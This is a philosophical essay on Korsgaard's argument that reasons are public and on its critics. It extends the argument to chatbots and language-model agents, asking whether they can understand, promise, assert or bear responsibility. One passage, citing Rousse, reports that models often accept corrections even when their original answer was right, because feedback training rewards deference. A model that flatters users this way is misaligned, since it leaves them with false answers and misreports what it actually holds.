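In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard tried to reach the strong thesis without relying on Wittgenstein. The book's main claim is that to act is to make oneself into a single agent. Someone who followed each impulse as it came would be "a mere heap" of impulses, and nothing she did would really be *her* doing. Korsgaard compares private reasons to toothbrushes: "They are all pretty much alike, but we must each have our own." If two people have only private reasons and want the same object, each may think they have a reason to shoot the other. Each can admit that the other's reason is just as good, and conclude that it would be wise to fire first.

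Korsgaard returns to the teacher and student from the 1996 book. The teacher suggests meeting right after class, but the student has another class then, so the teacher has to suggest another time. This is because the meeting is something they are going to do *together*, and if either fails to turn up, both have failed to do it. In planning it, the teacher must treat the student's class as bearing on what the teacher should do. The alternative would be to tell the student to skip the class. Korsgaard says that people who treated each other's reasons as mere tools and obstacles in this way would be in "a kind of war".

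De Maagt thinks that this argument fails as well. A racist could arrange his meetings with perfect consideration for people of his own race and refuse to do anything jointly with anyone else. He would meet every condition for shared action with the people he does act with. He could even buy bread from the people he despises, since a sale needn't be a shared action in Korsgaard's demanding sense. Korsgaard's examples leave a choice between respecting everyone and fighting everyone, but he does neither, and a great deal of injustice falls between the two.

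Korsgaard anticipates the complaint that shared action is optional, and replies that everyone has to act with at least one person, themselves. Her example, taken from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, is a young Russian socialist nobleman who will one day inherit large estates and means to give them to the peasants. Because he expects to grow conservative with age, he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to. Korsgaard thinks he is at war with himself, because he treats the reasons he will have later as obstacles. She asks why he can't hold himself to the plan if his wife can. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains sympathetically what that would involve. Instead of merely predicting his later opinions, the nobleman would have to ask whether they will be justified, and decide now whether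 the young socialist or the old conservative is right. Whatever reason he settled on would then have force for him at both ages, and Korsgaard thinks that sharing reasons across time in this way is what holds an agent together.

Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, reconstructs the complete argument in four steps, which in slightly simplified form are:

1. To interact with another person, in the sense of acting jointly, I must respect her humanity.
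2. I must interact with myself.
3. I can't restrict my interactions to a particular set of selves, because selves are made by acting and have no fixed boundaries beforehand.
4. So I must respect everyone's humanity.

Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, gives the nobleman a different reason for his plan, the old feudal idea that each nobleman should provide for *his own* serfs. This reason is private, since it gives him no interest in what happens to other noblemen's serfs. But it applies to him in old age just as it does in youth, so if he later keeps the estates, he will be going wrong by his own standard. He can therefore judge his future self, and hold himself to the plan, without public reasons. Garnett also observes that a thoroughly virtuous woman who learned that she was about to suffer a moral collapse might have a duty to plot against her future self, so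 such plotting doesn't show that a person's reasons are private. Garnett's objection seems to me very damaging, because an egoist who saves for retirement accepts that his reasons must hold across his own life without concluding that they hold across other people's.

Korsgaard's third step is meant to stop a person from respecting only his own reasons. She says that what counts as "my own reasons" is not settled before I choose, so a policy of respecting only those reasons is ill-formed. Walden imagines two settlers who have each just begun to build on a prairie without property lines. One suggests that they build a house together. The other can say that she would rather work on her own, although her house barely exists and nobody could yet draw its outline. A person can be equally unfinished and still know well enough that she is distinct from her neighbour.

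Walden also finds a familiar fallacy in the argument. No particular number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Similarly, there may be no sharp boundary between the people I have to act with and everyone else, but some people may still clearly fall outside the group. Lin thinks De Maagt's criticism overlooks the relation each of us has to herself, but agrees that the argument depends on the step from that relation to other people. Lin tries to defend this step by treating other people as possible selves.

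### Humanity as citizenship

In a later paper, still forthcoming when De Maagt discussed it in 2018, Korsgaard leaves out the publicity of reasons and uses an idea from her 1986 essay on Kant. She compares being human to being a citizen. Citizenship is a *normative standing*, a status that gives certain powers to whoever has it. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, and you answer that you are a citizen too, I can't reply that my citizenship carries the right to vote but that yours, as far as I am concerned, does not.

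Korsgaard thinks that we claim a standing of this kind whenever we act. We treat our ends as good because we have chosen them, and so in effect we make laws about what is valuable. She thinks our humanity, by which she means the power of rational choice, entitles us to do this. But everyone who has that power is equally entitled. I must therefore give your choices the standing I claim for mine, and not just admit that you must give it to them.

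De Maagt accepts this last step, which is essentially the one Beyleveld defends, but objects to what "humanity" means by the time the argument reaches it. In Stern's reconstruction, which De Maagt considers the strongest available, I can act for a reason only if I see some value in one of my identities. Unless I am a realist about value, I can see value in being a doctor or a father only because such identities give me a life with reasons in it. So I must value leading that sort of life, which is all that valuing my humanity means here. But then anyone who acts at all already values their humanity. Korsgaard herself writes that "there is no normativity if you cannot be wrong", and De Maagt applies this principle to her own argument. Since I could not fail to value my own humanity, a duty to value it would be as empty as the diarist's rule for writing "S".

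De Maagt allows that I *can* go wrong about other people, since I might fail to think that their lives as agents have any value. But he can't find anything I could do to them that would count as failing to respect that value. A person in chains can still step back from her impulses and ask what to do, so the capacity that deserves respect is intact. Even murder wouldn't count, because the victim is still an agent until he dies, and afterwards there is no agency left to respect.

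This objection is less strong than it looks. An official who turns a citizen away from the polling station doesn't destroy her citizenship, and she has a complaint precisely *because* she is still a citizen. If humanity is a standing, people can violate it while leaving it intact, and the slave is the obvious example. (Lin also thinks that the objection rests on misreadings of Korsgaard's larger argument, though one of them, suitably repaired, becomes a problem for all her arguments for publicity.)

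But the comparison with citizenship seems too convenient. A right to vote is already a claim on other people, because the clerk has to hand over a ballot. When I treat my ends as good, it isn't obvious that I am claiming anything from anyone. Ruth may think that her choice makes getting the tablet worthwhile *for her*, and accept that Paul's choice makes getting it worthwhile for him. To rule this out, Korsgaard has to show that choosing an end makes it valuable for everybody, which is the strong thesis again.

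### Walden's interpreters

Walden blames the failure of the 2009 argument on its starting point. He thinks that if a person can be an agent on her own, reflecting on her agency will never show that she owes anything to anybody else. He therefore tries to show that other people are involved in agency from the beginning.

An agent must have beliefs and intentions that are *about* particular things. Walden's example is Nigel, who wants to blow up Windsor Castle but makes all his plans for Buckingham Palace because his guidebook confuses the two. Nigel can't make his intention be about the castle just by taking it to be. Some fact about how he is connected to the world has to determine what it is about, and other people can discover such facts. Following Donald Davidson, Walden adds that these facts amount to an intention only as part of an interpretation that makes sense of Nigel as a whole.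 So an agent must be interpretable. Walden means interpretable by someone who knows everything that could be learned by observing Nigel, since actual observers are often ignorant or deceived. His claim is more modest than Wittgenstein's, because it allows Nigel to have private sensations.

An agent who reflects has to take account of the conditions on her actions, such as the weight of an object she wants to lift. According to Walden, the conditions of being interpretable are more like the rules of baseball than like an object's weight, because a baseball player has to recognize the umpire's authority to call him out. Interpreting people is a practice in which everyone has some say in what a person's behaviour amounts to. In a game of make-believe, for example, what counts as pretending to drink tea depends on how the other players would interpret it, though the view of a player who sees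 obscenity in everything counts for less. Walden concludes that a reflective agent must recognize other people's authority as interpreters. From this he hopes to derive a general duty to respect persons, but not a long list of moral rules.

His argument has an advantage over Korsgaard's, because nobody can avoid being open to interpretation by refusing to make appointments. That makes it a better answer to De Maagt's racist, who is as open to interpretation by the people he shuns as by anyone else. But the authority it gives those people is narrow. A batter who accepts that the umpire can call him out needn't care whether the umpire has a headache. Ruth may have a say in whether Paul's reaching for the box counts as helping himself or as passing her the tablet, but it doesn't follow that she has a say in which of those he should do.

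### The case for non-interference

These critics can all accept the thin thesis, and so can an egoist. The case for a stronger thesis doesn't rest entirely on Korsgaard's arguments. R. Jay Wallace, whom De Maagt lists among her critics, defended a publicity thesis of his own in 2009. *Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* describes the pattern he relies on. I have a stronger reason not to get in your way when you are buying a house you badly need than when you are buying a cup of coffee. My reason not to interfere varies in strength with your reason to act, and it seems to come from the same facts. Wallace thinks the best explanation is that reasons extend to other people by their nature.

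*Social Relations and Constructivist Publicity of Reasons* offers a different explanation, that people who live together share an intention to respect one another's important projects, each on the understanding that the others do too. The evidence is that we seem to have much less reason to avoid interfering with Bill, who tramples on other people's projects, than with Dave, who respects them. If reasons were public by nature, Bill's need for a sandwich should give us as much reason to act as Dave's.

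That isn't conclusive, because Bill's need may count just as much but be outweighed by what he deserves, and most people would hesitate to knock the sandwich out of his hand if he were starving. But it shows that the pattern has more than one explanation. On the rival one, reasons are public because of how we live rather than because of what reasons are.

Wallace's thesis is weaker than the one Korsgaard wanted. *The Publicity of Reasons and the Requirement of Non-Interference* (2011) addresses the worry that people also seem to have reasons to help one another, which a requirement of non-interference doesn't cover. If Wallace is right, Paul has some reason not to snatch the tablet from Ruth's hand, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to offer it to her. If only this weaker thesis is true, he can take the tablet himself even if he can correctly explain why she would have been glad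 to have it.

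## Korsgaard's argument applied to a system that speaks fluently

When Korsgaard gave her lectures in 1992, she could assume that anyone who understood her words also had a life, with appointments to keep and pains to avoid. A chatbot can use the words, but nobody has shown that it has such a life. Korsgaard doesn't discuss such systems, so this report extends her argument by putting one in the place of the person addressed and considering the three possible outcomes.

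### The called name and the tormentor

In the first case, someone calls your name as you walk along, and you must either stop or slight the caller. An ordinary chatbot computes nothing between messages, so a call has nothing to interrupt. The nearest equivalent is an agent, a language model that software runs in a loop to carry out a long task. Suppose an agent called Alice is renaming Paul's holiday photographs when he types "Alice!" The model writes, "Sorry, I'm in the middle of the 2019 folder. Should I stop?" Korsgaard treats this kind of excuse as a sign that the call has given someone a reason.

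In a person, the excuse comes with other signs. The walker finds it hard to carry on and has to muster some sense of rebellion to do it. Alice may find it no harder to ignore Paul than to answer him. A one-line instruction to finish the folder first would probably be enough to make it ignore him, and a standard model does about the same amount of computation per token either way. A simpler explanation of Alice's excuse is that interrupted people make excuses throughout the training corpus.

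Even an agent's name is less secure than a person's. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that, for an agent, being called Alice can simply mean that the token "Alice" must appear in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in other text that stays in its input. If someone changes the token to "Bob", the agent will answer to Bob. None of this proves that Paul's call gives Alice no reason to stop, but it removes the evidence that made the human case persuasive.

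For the second case, suppose a debt-collection firm sets a chatbot to send Ruth increasingly nasty messages through the night. She replies, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Korsgaard argues that a human tormentor who considers this question is bound by his own answer, because he would resent the same treatment.

The chatbot may well write that it would hate such treatment, and stop. But the argument depends on what the addressee would resent, not on what it writes. If no message at any hour could bother the chatbot, the true answer to Ruth's question is that it wouldn't mind, and no obligation follows.

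A human tormentor who resists the argument admits that he is someone but refuses to see himself as *just* someone. A chatbot could instead deny that it is anyone. Korsgaard's reply to the egoist seems to rule out this denial too, because on her view whoever hears words as words has already admitted to being someone. Either that inference also holds for chatbots, or it needs a premise she left out.

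### Three possible outcomes

If the chatbot understands Ruth and is therefore obligated to stop, then linguistic skill alone is enough to make something a moral subject. Korsgaard hints at this conclusion in parts of the lectures, where she suggests that language compels people to deliberate together about what to do, just as it compels them to think together.

But this is very hard to believe of a model that has had only pretraining. Given the start of the exchange, such a model will write the collector's next threat, then Ruth's next plea, then another threat, with equal ease. It would be odd to say that Ruth's plea obligates a system that is also writing her lines. Post-training makes the model keep to one part, but it isn't clear why that should give it duties.

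Korsgaard's wider theory also counts against this outcome. She defines obligation as "the reflective rejection of a threat to your identity", where your identity is a description under which you value yourself. A woman who sees that ignoring a plea would make her a brute sees a threat to such an identity. If a fluent system has no identity of this kind, it cannot have obligations under her definition.

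The chatbot may not understand Ruth, which would leave Korsgaard's argument intact, since she claims only that people who understand one another's words can obligate one another. But we can't use the chatbot's performance to show that it doesn't understand. Korsgaard's example of understanding is the command to picture a yellow spot, which is hard to resist but possible to get wrong. An image generator will also draw a yellow spot on command, and it makes a mistake if it draws a pink one.

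Philosophers who deny that chatbots really speak appeal to what underlies the chatbots' output. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, and that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them. It concludes that models lack such a theory and so cannot perform speech acts such as promising or asking. This conclusion depends on an empirical claim about what models can learn, which experiments could refute.

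Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, thinks these disputes conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. One kind of representation involves the inferences that connect a word to other words, and another involves tracking the environment. A chatbot might understand "stop" in the inferential sense but lack something else that people have.

Korsgaard denies that meanings are entities in the mind, so she can't easily say that the chatbot lacks some inner item. She would have to say that it doesn't stand in the right relations, and specify which ones.

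The remaining possibility is that the chatbot understands Ruth but is not bound. It would then give the egoist a counterexample to the step from shared meanings to shared reasons.

This would help the egoist less than he might hope, because he has headaches and plans and so can't claim the chatbot's exemption. Korsgaard could restrict her conclusion to beings that already have reasons, and say that sharing a language is enough for them to share reasons. But then hearing words as words is no longer enough to make a hearer someone. She would need to say what else is required and show that this brings shared reasons with it, which is the step the egoist has disputed all along.

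Whether the chatbot fails to understand or understands without being bound depends on what we mean by "understand". If understanding only requires drawing the right inferences and responding aptly, current models understand a great deal, and they are a counterexample of this limited kind. If understanding a plea also requires taking it as a claim on oneself, they probably don't understand Ruth. But the egoist doesn't understand her in that sense either, so Korsgaard can't use his understanding against him. The limited counterexample therefore seems the most plausible outcome.

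In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) asks who is responsible for what chatbots say. He argues for a related dilemma, that either chatbots don't speak at all or we need to broaden our notion of responsibility. Neither option allows for a speaker that understands but has no obligations.

### Whose rule was broken?

In a person, Korsgaard's legislator and citizen are the thinking self and the acting self. An invented case helps show whether a chatbot has anything similar. Paul is planning a ferry crossing, and the chatbot writes that it will give all times on the 24-hour clock from now on. Two turns later it writes that the evening ferry leaves at 6:40. When Paul points out that the chatbot promised to use the 24-hour clock, it replies that he is right and the time is 18:40.

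English speakers collectively settle that twenty to seven in the evening is written "18:40" on the 24-hour clock, not "6:40". Without such a standard, nobody could say that the chatbot had broken a rule. But the language community doesn't require anyone to use the 24-hour clock. The chatbot would have broken the community's rule by writing "18:40" and calling that the 12-hour clock.

The developer never made a rule about ferry times, but has presumably trained the model to stick to what it has written. Sanwoolu (2025) observes that people already judge software correct or incorrect by its specification without treating it as a moral agent. When a banking program overpays a customer, it has malfunctioned, and nobody blames the program. The ferry slip can fairly be described the same way. This makes the developer a legislator without making the model a citizen, because disobeying a law is more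 than failing to conform to it. A stopped clock, for example, fails to do what its maker intended without disobeying anyone.

The rule is the chatbot's own only if whatever laid it down bound whatever broke it. The transcript connects the two, because the software supplies it to the model again at each turn. If the conversation gets so long that the software drops the beginning, the promise has no further effect. If someone edits the transcript so that the chatbot appears to have promised to use the 12-hour clock, it will probably apologise for writing "18:40". A forged diary entry might also fool Marta about what she had resolved, but she would have some chance of catching the forgery, because making the resolution left traces in her that aren't in the diary.

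It is also unclear what "the chatbot" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) separates the question of what a model's "I" picks out from the question of which changes it survives, and describes five self-conceptions. Three of them give quite different answers in the ferry case:

- On one, the self is the immediate subject of present experience. A self of that sort would be gone two turns later, and Korsgaard denies that an acting self can exist only at a moment.
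- On another, the self is a whole lineage of models. Next year's version would then have inherited the promise about the clock.
- A third, modelled on Korsgaard's practical identity, identifies the self with what it is trying to bring about. If the chatbot is trying to get Paul to the harbour on time, it has a reason of its own to write "18:40".

The goal-based conception suits the case best. But it assumes that the chatbot is trying to do something, and that Paul isn't just using it for his own purposes.

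Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, would say that the chatbot's apology doesn't withdraw anything. He argues that when a model writes that it was mistaken, it produces a suitable response to the correction but doesn't give up a commitment *because* the world has shown it to be false. To do that, a system would have to keep its earlier claims as positions it had taken, detect conflicts among them, have its own drive to get things right, and revise its standing view when it met an error. He says that current models often accept a correction even when their original answer was right, and that training on human feedback encourages this by rewarding deference.

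Paul could check this by complaining that the chatbot has broken its rule again when it correctly gives a morning departure as "06:40". If it apologises just as readily, its apologies don't depend on whether it broke the rule. Rousse thinks that a system with real commitments would sometimes stand its ground or ask for evidence, but a developer could train for that too. Rousse also thinks that retraining, rolling back to earlier versions and running many copies at once disrupt the continuity that accountability requires. Engineers might change some of those practices, but it would still be hard to tell whether a system that kept its commitments and revised them at the right moments did so for the right kind of reason.

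Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, notes that Brandom and Korsgaard both give the self the task of removing its own incompatible commitments. In the ferry case, Paul did this for the chatbot. The chatbot made a mistake by the community's standard, and the developer's training probably explains why it corrected the mistake so smoothly, but we need not suppose that it broke a law of its own.

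### Pain and the other animals

Near the end of the lectures, in a passage about pain that has little to do with speech, Korsgaard says where she thinks reasons come from. Pain looks like a problem for her because it seems to be a private sensation that is bad in itself. She denies that its painfulness consists entirely in how the sensation feels. Nausea, migraine and pinpricks feel quite different, but they have in common that we are inclined to fight them. She thinks this is why lying down or taking a tranquillizer helps, even though the sensations don't change.

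Korsgaard argues that pain is the perception of a reason, not a reason itself. An animal that needs food has a reason to eat, which is that it will die if it doesn't. It doesn't know that it has this reason, but it perceives the threat by getting hungry, and finds the hunger unpleasant enough to act on.

The animal can have a reason because of the kind of thing it is. Following Aristotle, Korsgaard describes a living thing as organised to keep itself being what it is, so a threat to its existence matters to it without anyone having to say so. She defines pain as the *unreflective* rejection of a threat to one's identity, and obligation as the *reflective* rejection of such a threat. On her account, a dog that snatches its paw from a hot stove and a woman who finds that she cannot betray a friend are both rejecting threats to their identities.

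Korsgaard thinks a dog can also give people reasons. She had argued that people obligate one another by getting into one another's consciousness, which they do by talking. She now says that an animal's cries are "no more mere noise than the words of a person". She argues this step only briefly, and an egoist can accept that a yelp expresses pain and still ask why that is a reason for *him*. But if she is right, words are only one way of conveying a reason that already exists.

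On Korsgaard's account, a dog has reasons without having any words, so reasons do not come from fluency. A chatbot can write "Please stop, this hurts", but the words would express a reason only if the system were organised to preserve something and could perceive a threat to it.

Suppose an agent whose task is to keep a website online restarts the server that the agent itself runs on. It has preserved itself, but only as a means to the task, and it might shut itself down just as readily if the task required that. An animal has no such further task. This difference doesn't depend on what the thing is made of, so a conscious machine whose good and bad experiences led it to look after itself would seem to meet Korsgaard's conditions. The line also need not be sharp. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard holds that animals have unified selves to different degrees, and that the extent to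 which things can be good or bad for them varies accordingly.

Her later book *Fellow Creatures* relies even less on speech. *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) explains that its argument begins with how we regard our own ends. We think that achieving them is good from other people's point of view as well as our own, so we expect others not to interfere without an important reason, and even to help if we need it. According to the argument, we should then take the same attitude to others' ends. An egoist can reject the starting point by holding that his ends are good only for him. But a chatbot that understands speech and has no ends isn't a counterexample, because the argument never appeals to understanding speech.

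A dog can obligate people even though they can't obligate it. Rousse discusses the opposite case, a system competent enough to be a moral agent but without experiences, so that nobody could wrong it. He says Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have both recently suggested that this might be possible. Korsgaard's lectures leave little room for it, because she says that a person's human identity depends on her animal identity, and such a system would have a version of human identity without an animal one.

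### Other Kantian accounts of artificial agency

Sanwoolu also argues that AI systems are not Kantian agents because they are *heteronomous*, meaning that their law comes from outside them, in this case from their programming. By itself, this argument would also rule out Marta as an agent, since she got most of her principles from her parents and teachers. On Korsgaard's test, a principle is Marta's own if she endorses it on reflection, wherever it came from.

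Sanwoolu claims that something can follow Kantian principles without being a Kantian agent. A child told not to lie may tell the truth consistently before understanding why it matters. Similarly, a developer could have a model formulate a maxim, the principle behind an action, and test whether everyone could act on it.

Sanwoolu tried this with Google's Gemini, using the case of Harry, who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini described Harry's maxim as using such an oven even though it wastes energy, and judged his action unethical. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, one that Gemini gave was that Harry uses this oven because he can't afford a better one, which it called "trickier". The verdict on Harry depended heavily on which maxim the model wrote first. Even if a model always chose the right maxim, it would only be applying universality, which the egoist accepts. It could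 work out what anyone in Harry's position may do without Harry's need for bread giving the model itself any reason.

In *Can AI Will?*, Jo argues that AI lacks desire. Kant held that an "I think" must be able to accompany all my thoughts. Jo argues that moral agency needs a parallel "I will", with which a person ascribes conflicting desires to herself and unites them under a law of her own. Jo says that however intelligent AI models become, they only mimic agency unless they themselves desire what they compute to be desirable.

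This fits well with Korsgaard's footnote on incentives, in which other people's needs come up for consideration alongside our own inclinations. When Paul considers Ruth's wish for the last tablet, he has his own headache to weigh against it, while the chatbot on his phone has nothing of its own to weigh. It can't be an egoist, so it deserves no credit for treating Ruth and Paul evenly.

### Social use and mutual recognition

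Korsgaard, Rousse and Jo all look for something in how a system relates to itself. Gert's reading of Wittgenstein instead plays down the first-person standpoint and stresses what words do between people, even words for sensations and intentions. Gert is writing about human beings, but his approach, applied to the ferry case, would have us ask what the promise did rather than look for an inner legislator. Paul relied on the promise, complained when the chatbot broke it, and got the right time. It wouldn't matter that the model may have had no inner statement of the rule to consult, because on this view people who follow rules needn't have one either.

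Attention to social use doesn't always favour the model, though. When Ruth says she has a headache, people lower their voices and fetch her a glass of water. Nobody does this for a chatbot that writes the same words, so the words don't have the same use. If people began to treat chatbots this way, a follower of Wittgenstein might have to say that the meaning of the words was changing, while Korsgaard could say that people were making a mistake.

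In *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, Samuel (2022) develops a more demanding social view, on which being an agent requires mutual recognition. He describes Korsgaard's picture of agency as "inside-out", meaning that a person first stands in a relation to herself and can then extend it to any others she meets. For the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, agency is "outside-in", meaning that nobody can be an agent without already standing in relations of recognition with actual people. Korsgaard thinks a call can give a reason to someone who is already an agent, whereas Fichte thinks we become agents through such a summons.

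Recognition in this sense has to be mutual, and Samuel describes two friends in a park whose recognition is not quite mutual. The man sees the woman looking into a restaurant, and she sees his reflection in the window. Each recognises the other, but they share nothing because neither knows that the other has noticed.

Recognising someone also involves letting her judgement challenge one's own. If she treats an object as holy and it seems ordinary to me, I have to wonder at least briefly whether I have missed something. Samuel contrasts this kind of challenge with the kind posed by "a malfunctioning recognition machine".

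Samuel isn't discussing AI, but his contrast applies to it easily. If the chatbot gives the ferry's departure time as 18:40 and Paul's ticket shows 19:10, Paul may wonder whether the ticket is out of date. But he might wonder the same if a printed timetable showed 18:40. For mutual recognition, the chatbot would also have to recognise Paul and be aware that he recognised it, and he can't bring this about by being polite to it.

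Samuel's view suggests a route to agency that Korsgaard's doesn't. Parents call a baby by its name for months before it turns its head, and on Fichte's view being called helps the baby become someone who can answer. People often call chatbots by name too, but a chatbot whose parameters stay fixed, unlike a baby, retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless its software stores a note.

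## Whether language models can make commitments and answer for them

When Paul complained that the chatbot had broken its promise about the 24-hour clock, he was holding it to its word. Korsgaard would ask whether the chatbot had bound itself. Two other American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, would start from Paul's complaint, because they think knowledge and reasons belong to a practice in which people hold one another to what they say.

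In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars argued that to call something knowledge is to place it in the space of reasons, of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than to describe anyone's state of mind. Paul describes Ruth's state of mind if he says that she is *sure* the train stops in Basel, but if he says that she *knows* it does, he places her claim in the space of reasons. Ruth might feel just as sure after a lucky guess as after reading the timetable, but only the timetable would give her a good answer to "How do you know?"

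Brandom built a theory of meaning on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone who makes a claim undertakes a *commitment*, so other people may ask her to defend it. She also needs *entitlement*, the right to make it, which she has if she can give good grounds for the claim or refer the questioner to someone who can. When Paul says that Ruth knows where the train stops, he treats her as committed and entitled to the claim, and he commits himself to it too.

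### A score sheet for copper

For Brandom, a claim's meaning depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. If a rod is copper all through, it conducts electricity and isn't aluminium all through. No rod can be both copper and aluminium all through, so anyone who says one is has made a mistake that others can point out. Speakers therefore practise what Brandom calls scorekeeping, which means keeping track of what each of them has claimed, what else those claims commit them to, and whether they have a right to them.

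Suppose Jon is clearing out his uncle's workshop and offers Marta a metal rod. Her score sheet for him might look like this:

| What happens | What Jon is committed to | Whether he is entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Jon says that the rod is copper all through. | It is copper. It conducts electricity. It is not aluminium. | Yes, for now. Marta has no reason to doubt him. |
| Marta picks it up and says that it is much too light for copper. | The same claims. | In doubt until he answers her. |
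| Jon says that his uncle kept it in a box marked "copper". | The same claims, and that the label was right. | Still in doubt, because a label doesn't explain the weight. |
| Marta scratches the rod and finds silvery metal underneath. | The same claims, which now conflict with what they can both see. | No. |
| Jon says, "You're right, it's only plated." | It has a copper coating. The claim that it is copper all through is gone. | Yes. The scratch supports the new claim. |

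Jon may never have thought about whether the rod conducts electricity, but Marta can hold him to the claim that it does, because it follows from his saying that the rod is copper. His commitments therefore go beyond his beliefs. After he withdraws what he said, he may still say that the rod conducts, since aluminium conducts too, but he needs a new ground. If Marta had already told Paul that the rod was copper, relying on Jon's word, she would have lost her entitlement to that claim when Jon lost his.

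Marta's sheet is only one of several. Jon also keeps one for her, and they may disagree about what follows from a claim. Brandom models the settling of such disagreements on judge-made law. A judge who departs from precedent must justify the departure to later judges, who may overturn it, so no judge's decision is final.

On this account, reasons for belief are public in the strong sense that Korsgaard wants reasons for action to be. The rod's lightness counts against Jon's claim for Jon as much as for Marta, and he can't sensibly answer that it is a reason only for her. An egoist can accept this and remain an egoist, because he denies only that Ruth's headache gives Paul a reason to do anything. So even a chatbot that played Brandom's game perfectly might share people's reasons for belief without sharing their reasons for action.

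### The parrot and the two-year-old

A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room gets cold, and it may detect cold more reliably than the people in the room, but nobody thinks it has claimed anything. Brandom's own example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot doesn't treat being red as a way of being coloured, or as excluding being green, and would presumably squawk "That is green!" at the same things if trained to.

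Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, explain Brandom's view of what a listener can learn from the parrot. If the parrot reliably squawks at red things, Marta can infer from a squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. Her premise is *the fact that it squawked*. When Jon tells her that something is red, she can also use *what he said* as a premise and ask him to defend it.

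Some of a claim's consequences are actions. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces, "The house is on fire." If she isn't about to grab her favourite toy and run, he says, she hasn't grasped what she said.

A current language model can say far more about Jon's rod than the parrot could. Given the rod's size and weight, it can write that a copper rod of that size would weigh about three times as much, and that Jon should withdraw his claim. Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green. But they say it can't stop when a light turns red, or be responsible if it fails to stop.

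Whether a model can stop at a red light depends on what engineers have connected it to. An agent that looks after a data centre might report that the server room is on fire, call the fire brigade and copy the files to another building. It would then have drawn the practical conclusion that the two-year-old missed. If it reported the fire and then sent the nightly backup to the burning room, it would have missed that conclusion as she did. The need to act on one's words therefore doesn't rule out machines in general, and the case against them rests mostly on responsibility.

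### Tools and players

The simplest way to keep chatbots out of the space of reasons is to call them tools. People say that a thermometer "says" 38.5, but the doctor claims that the patient has a fever and must defend that claim. On this view, a diagnostic program is just a much more complicated instrument. That complexity is a problem because a doctor who can't check how the program reached its result may be unable to give her patient any reason for the diagnosis beyond the program's past record.

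Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, rejects the idea that complexity disqualifies AI systems. He argues that a system built on a deep neural network can still count as a rational agent, and that being able to play Brandom's game of exchanging reasons is enough to place it in the space of reasons. He is surely right about complexity. Marta can't inspect Jon's brain, and she doesn't need to, because she can ask him for his grounds. An opaque *tool* is a problem because its user has to supply the reasons, whereas a player supplies its own. (Whether the reasons that a model states are the ones that moved it is a separate matter, and an experimental one.)

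The condition that a system "can play the game" could mean two things. Chess programs play chess without having agreed to the rules, because playing chess is just making the right moves. If giving reasons is like chess, a model that makes the right claims, challenges and withdrawals is a player. If it is more like betting, a player must also be able to pay if it loses. Brandom seems to lean towards the easier condition, since in 2008 he described the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, as quite appropriate. The test would have to be demanding, because much ordinary conversation consists of pleasantries that nobody is expected to defend. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) tested a Claude model and found that it stayed coherent under challenge but did not "cleanly own withdrawals", though he examined only one answer.

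Brandom's theory is also a theory of meaning, and a model might do better by that measure. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, note that models learn to infer "this is a fruit" from "this is an apple" by learning how people use the words, without being given the general premise that all apples are fruit. Brandom thinks people's grasp of such inferences also comes before formal logic, which only makes them explicit.

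But language models fit best with a theory that Brandom rejects, *hyper-inferentialism*, on which meaning consists only of inferences between claims. His own *strong inferentialism* also includes the circumstances in which people apply a word, such as what they perceive. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that a model trained only on text may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism. They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably accept the change, whereas a child who had seen apples would have grounds to object. A model that also takes in images could come closer to Brandom's theory.

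Arai and Tsugawa go further when they say that a model that outputs "P is true" is expressing its internal state of commitment to P. For Brandom, commitment isn't an internal state. Jon was committed to the rod's conducting electricity before he had thought of it, because Marta could properly hold him to it. A model may have an internal state that makes it consistently write "P" and still not be committed to P in this sense. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are rational agents of the sort Brandom has in mind.

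*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) separates the claim that models have inferential meaning from the claim that their words refer to things. Neither claim implies that a model asserts anything. The sentence "The train is late" in a phrasebook has a meaning and refers to trains, but the phrasebook doesn't assert that the train is late.

### Responsibility as a condition of assertion

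Sparrow and Flenady argue that no machine can tell anyone anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to do something for which one is responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its outputs.
3. So machines can't assert anything.
4. So what a machine outputs gives people, by itself, no reason to believe or do anything.

A person can change this by vouching for the machine. If an engineer who has studied a program's record says its results are reliable, she takes on the commitment that the machine can't, and other people may then rely on her assurance. Sparrow and Flenady think this happens so routinely that people hardly notice it, and that people believe they are relying on the machine when they are relying on whoever vouches for it. When nobody vouches for the machine, there is what Sparrow and Flenady call a "testimony gap", a term modeled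 on the more familiar "responsibility gap", which occurs when a machine does harm and no person seems to be to blame.

They do not argue for the second step at length, because they take it to be close to a consensus. Their own explanation of it comes from Wittgenstein. People rely on faces and tones of voice to tell remorse from mere annoyance at being caught, and a machine has nothing comparable. If someone said that a filing cabinet felt remorse, nobody could check. But they let readers prefer another explanation, as long as those readers agree that machines aren't moral agents.

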